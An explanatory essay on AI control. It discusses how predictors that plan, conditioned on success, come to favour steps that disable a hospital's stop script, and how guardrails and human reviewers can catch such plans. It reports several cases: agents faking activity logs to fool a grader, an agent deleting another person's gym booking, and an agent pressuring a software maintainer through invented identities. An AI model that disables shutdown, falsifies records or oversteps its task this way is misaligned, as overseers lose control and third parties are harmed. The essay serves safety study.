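Selecting the training data changes P(plan). The hospital could delete every job in which somebody suspended the stop script, or record new demonstrations by engineers who never touch it. Suspending the script then never appears in the data, but the model will probably still give it some probability.

A finite number of examples can't prove that something never happens. If a learner starts out treating every rate of disabling as equally likely, then after n jobs without any disabling it gives disabling a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next job, which is about 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean jobs. If the operators let 1 job in 8,000 run, conditioning on success multiplies the odds of disabling by 8,000, so the hospital would need about 800,000 clean jobs to keep the resulting probability below 1%. A learner with better initial assumptions would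 need fewer. A language model is also trained on manuals and forum posts about revoking permissions, so it can produce that step even if no hospital record contains it.

Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic predictor can give such a step a probability of exactly zero, but it may do the same to useful steps. In the extreme case, it gives every action zero probability, and the system can only ask for help.

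Developers can also select training data to influence which authors the model predicts. Hubinger and colleagues consider removing all AI-written text, hoping the model will learn that AI systems exist but never write the documents it predicts. If some AI text slips through, the training data will contradict this lesson. A capable AI could also persuade a person to write what it wants. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* considers removing text that makes a manipulative AI seem likely, but warns that the smaller training set would produce a less capable model.

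Selecting data can still help even if it doesn't eliminate the problem, as the good examples of AI behaviour did for Tice and colleagues, but it helps much less when the operators stop nearly every job.

### Lowering the temperature

Temperature acts on the product of the two terms. With only two options, lowering the temperature therefore makes disabling less likely only if disabling is still the less likely option after conditioning.

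The program can avoid part of this problem by applying the temperature to P(plan) alone. It would use the model to compute a plan's probability with and without the success condition. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the factor by which conditioning on success changes the plan's probability. For a temperature of one half, the program squares the probability without the condition, multiplies by that factor and rescales. In the case where the operators let 1 job in 8,000 run, the probability of disabling falls from 98.8% to about 45% instead of rising.

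With more than two options, lowering the temperature can make a rare step more likely. Suppose disabling the button takes one standard command, with a probability of 1%, while the other 99% is spread over 990 ways of carrying on, each with a probability of 0.1%. Disabling is ten times as likely as any single alternative, so at a temperature of one half its probability rises from 1% to about 9%. To prevent this, a program would have to group equivalent actions before lowering the temperature, which is easy in an Atari game but difficult for free text.

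### Predicting people's work

Hubinger and colleagues would ask a predictor for the most useful things that people would write, rather than plan with it directly. The plans then come from human authors.

Building such a prompt takes some care. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated an explanation that there is no single solution, as a document with that title probably would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, the model generated the introduction to a report that supposedly presented a solution. They note that the user still can't tell whether this is the model's best attempt at a solution or just a prediction of a document that supposedly has one.

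They would therefore train the model on documents labeled with a date and a web address. A user could then ask for a post from a trusted research forum on a chosen date. Developers would have to keep these labels genuine throughout training so that the model doesn't learn to discount them. A future date might produce better research, but the models they tried seemed to treat text from the future as fiction. One model often classified newspaper excerpts as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates.

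The hospital could ask for a memo from its database team to the operators that proposes steps for moving the patient records, dated 2015, when no AI agent could have written a competent one. The prompt doesn't mention success, so plans that disable the button get no extra weight. An engineer might still propose suspending the stop script, but the operators would read that proposal in the memo. The memo would be only as good as such memos usually are, and it wouldn't cover newer software.

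For harder problems, the user has to ask for better work than people normally produce, which means conditioning the model again. Hubinger and colleagues discuss adding events that would hold back AI, such as the destruction of chip factories or a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. None of these can reduce the probability of an AI author below the probability that a powerful AI already exists, because that AI could fake the later evidence. The user also can't safely get a century of research by feeding each predicted year into the next prompt. It is stranger for a year of work to appear overnight than to take a year, so an AI becomes a better explanation. Running many short predictions in parallel avoids this, but only for problems that people can split up. No version of the method can safely go beyond what some group of humans could achieve.

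*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* compares the danger of a manipulated prediction with two others: running out of time, and causing a disaster by acting in the real world. Let c be the chance that a real attempt succeeds, and n the probability the model gives to a world without a manipulative AI. The essay assumes that such an AI could meet any condition, and that a single manipulated answer is fatal. If the user conditions on success, the chance of an honest answer is

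n × c / (n × c + 1 − n)

This is better than c whenever n is above 1/(2 − c). For a plan that would hardly ever work, n only has to be slightly over 50%, but for a plan with a 90% chance of working, it has to be over 91%. The essay also considers a plan with an easy step that succeeds 90% of the time and a hard step that succeeds 10% of the time. If n is 90%, the options compare as follows:

| Approach | Chance of success |
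|---|---|
| Carry out both steps | 9% |
| Predict the easy step, carry out the hard one | 9% |
| Carry out the easy step, predict the hard one | 43% |
| Predict each step separately | 42% |
| Predict both steps together | 45% |

In these figures, a failed attempt counts as no better than a manipulated answer. That may be reasonable for someone trying to solve alignment before others build a dangerous AI. But a failed database transfer delays the hospital by just a few weeks, so the hospital should only accept a much smaller risk of manipulation.

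The predicted researchers only need to write the answer down, because the user can apply it in this world even if the researchers' plan leaves them no chance to apply it in their own. But only text carries over, so a policy victory or a well-trained team in the predicted world doesn't help anyone here.

A commenter on the essay suggested choosing the condition at random, so that a manipulative AI couldn't know which one to satisfy. The author replied with an example of four mutually exclusive events, each with a probability of 1/8. Picking one at random doubles the odds of manipulation, because the AI guesses correctly a quarter of the time. Asking for "any of the four" also doubles them and gives the same benefit. Randomising seems no better than using a broader condition, although the author wanted a proof before giving up on the idea.

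### A separate estimate of harm

The guardrail in the Scientist AI design checks a finished proposal. It doesn't change P(success | plan) or P(plan), but adds a third factor, the probability that the plan passes the check. In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper, the predictor considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimates the probability that the proposal violates at least one of them. If this probability is above a threshold, the program rejects the proposal. The hospital's rule might be that operators must be able to stop the run. A plan that starts the irreversible part at 3 a.m. satisfies this rule if the rule only requires a working stop button, but violates it if someone must also be awake to press the button.

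The 2026 version compares releasing an answer with withholding it. Where H is the harmful event, c is the context and Q is the predictor's probability, the program calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | c, release) − logit Q(H | c, withhold)

and withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a limit the designers choose. The logit is the log-odds. Both terms treat the release as an intervention, so the predictor estimates what the release would cause. Suppose the operators have a 0.1% chance of losing control if the program withholds a plan and 5% if it releases it. Δ is then about 4, and a limit of 1 blocks the plan. A plan that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% has a Δ of about 0.7 and passes.

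Ten answers that each double the odds of losing control would all pass, but together they could raise the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable releases can add up this way, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among them. The hospital therefore has a reason to submit the whole plan at once instead of one step a day. The rule also relies on withholding being the cautious choice, but doing nothing may be more harmful halfway through a transfer, when some records are in each database.

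The estimate of harm may be wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a predictor with several rival theories, one of which is right, though it isn't known which. Averaging the theories' estimates can hide a danger that only a minority of them predict. Suppose a theory with 95% of the weight puts the risk of deleting old accounts at 0.1%, while a theory with the other 5% puts it at 90%. The average is 4.6%, which passes a threshold of 5%. A cautious guardrail uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible. Here that is 90%, so it blocks the plan. The paper proves that this estimate is at least as high as the true risk with a chosen level of confidence, provided that the true theory is among those considered and the set of plausible theories is wide enough.

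One experiment tested several guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a single payout is too high. The agent wants high payouts, so its goal conflicts with safety. A very cautious guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed frequent explosions if it accepted a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk lead to an explosion about 93% of the time.

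### Why a check may be easier than a condition

With an ideal predictor, a separate check that a plan keeps oversight intact would add nothing, because conditioning on success with intact oversight already accounts for that probability. Real predictors are approximate, and predicting a plan from the desired outcome requires different things from the data than checking whether a given plan keeps oversight intact.

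In 10,000 of the hard jobs from the example of the oversight condition, about 100 involve disabling the button, 200 involve concealing something, and only one is a success with intact oversight. A model that has to generate such a success therefore has one example to learn from, while a model that has to recognise lost oversight has 300 examples of it and 9,700 of intact oversight, because failed jobs count too. Hubinger and colleagues point out that some things are far easier to check than to produce, such as the prime factors of a 617-digit number, but they add that the reverse may hold for other problems.

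How hard it is to spot interference with shutdown depends on the plan. "Remove the operators' permission to run the stop script" is easy to recognise. The checker needs to know how the hospital's switch works to recognise that deleting old accounts would lock the operators out. If a plan says "run the attached program", the checker has to work out what the program does. The check can also repeat the mistake that produced the plan. If the same predictor is used for both, and it gives too low a probability to harm from suspending a stop script, it will both propose the step and approve it.

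The 2025 design would also refuse questions with very improbable premises, because the predictor's answers to them become unreliable and a capable system might exploit a loophole in the safety rule. The hospital's premise, success with oversight intact, has a probability of about 1 in 10,300, so a strict limit might reject the question before anyone sees a plan.

### Drawing plans until one passes

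If the guardrail rejects a plan, the program can draw another. Suppose it samples from the successful plans for a million hard jobs, and 97 of those plans are open, 8,000 disable the button and 8,000 conceal something. The guardrail catches 99% of the disabling plans and 90% of the concealing ones, and never blocks an open one. It therefore lets through 97 open plans, 80 disabling plans and 800 concealing plans. A program that keeps drawing until a plan passes needs about 16 draws on average, and 90% of the accepted plans violate oversight. For 99% of accepted plans to be open, the guardrail could miss only about 1 bad plan in 16,000.

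When the operators stop half of the jobs, about 2% of the successful plans disable the button, and the same guardrail reduces this to about 1 in 5,000 accepted plans. A high rejection rate is therefore a sign that more of the accepted plans may disable the button too.

*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, limits the number of attempts. Its guardrail can allow an action or block it as unrelated or unsafe. A blocked agent receives feedback and proposes something else, but the task ends as a failure after three rejected proposals in the same state. If the hospital's program stopped after three independent draws, it would get no plan 83% of the time, a bad plan 15% of the time and an open plan 2% of the time. Feedback could change these figures in either direction. A predictor that receives the objection predicts what somebody wrote next, and people sometimes remove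 the offending step and sometimes describe it differently.

Discarding a plan doesn't change the predictor, so the only bad plans that pass are ones the guardrail would have missed anyway. But if developers retrain the predictor on plans that passed, training rewards whatever gets past the guardrail. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* says it is an open problem how to ensure that the agent making the proposals hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

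Agents have already tried to get past checks by falsifying records of what they did. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe OpenAI agents that found a shortcut to the answers in a set of cybersecurity tests. The agents expected the automated grader to inspect their activity records, although it checked only the answers, and they developed ways to make a record show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A predictor asked how such an agent completed a job could reproduce the trick, even though these agents weren't pure predictors.

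Extra draws can also increase the chance of predicting a manipulative AI. Hubinger and colleagues note that if each draw independently has a probability p of predicting one, the user should expect to see one after about 1/p draws. The number of draws matters much less if only the user is uncertain whether such an AI exists and the model is already certain. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* warns that an AI could hide its traces from the internet to keep the model uncertain, which would make the draws vary more.

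### Plans that people can understand

Lu and Bengio would put the guardrail inside a wider system that can also send the plan back for revision, switch to a safer fallback or refer the decision to a person. In their example of a software patch, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The hospital's reviewers could see similar estimates next to each step of the transfer.

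People need to see the plans before the program acts. Lu and Bengio report that an Australian user asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent removed the person at the front of the queue. The user told it to reverse this immediately, but it couldn't restore the reservation.

Reviewers also have to understand what they are approving. If a plan contains 2,000 commands and they have time to read only 100, chosen at random, they will miss a single command that suspends the stop script 95% of the time. Predicted human plans have an advantage because people usually write plans for colleagues to read. Hubinger and colleagues discuss asking for machine-checkable proofs instead, but doubt proofs would cover most of what people want from a powerful AI. For instance, a proof could establish that a script never changes the operators' permissions, but not that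 the daily report will give them an accurate picture.

The Scientist AI is supposed to help by explaining its estimates, and users could ask for more detail on any part of an explanation. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues accepted that the most precise answers would often remain intuitive, much as a physicist can predict how water will flow without explaining the reasoning. Their 2026 paper adds that some of the predictor's internal knowledge might never appear in its explanations.

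Reviewers can come under pressure too. Lu and Bengio describe a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project. The agent invented online identities to make the change look independently supported, and kept pressing the maintainer after the harmful code was discovered. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the author of a plan, whether a person or an AI, from contacting the reviewers.

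The simplest rule is to refuse any step that the reviewers can't explain. This also excludes some good plans, since the hospital can use only methods that its staff could follow from start to finish. The loss is probably small for a database transfer. For a task that no person understands, the reviewers would have to rely on the predictor's explanation or do without the plan.
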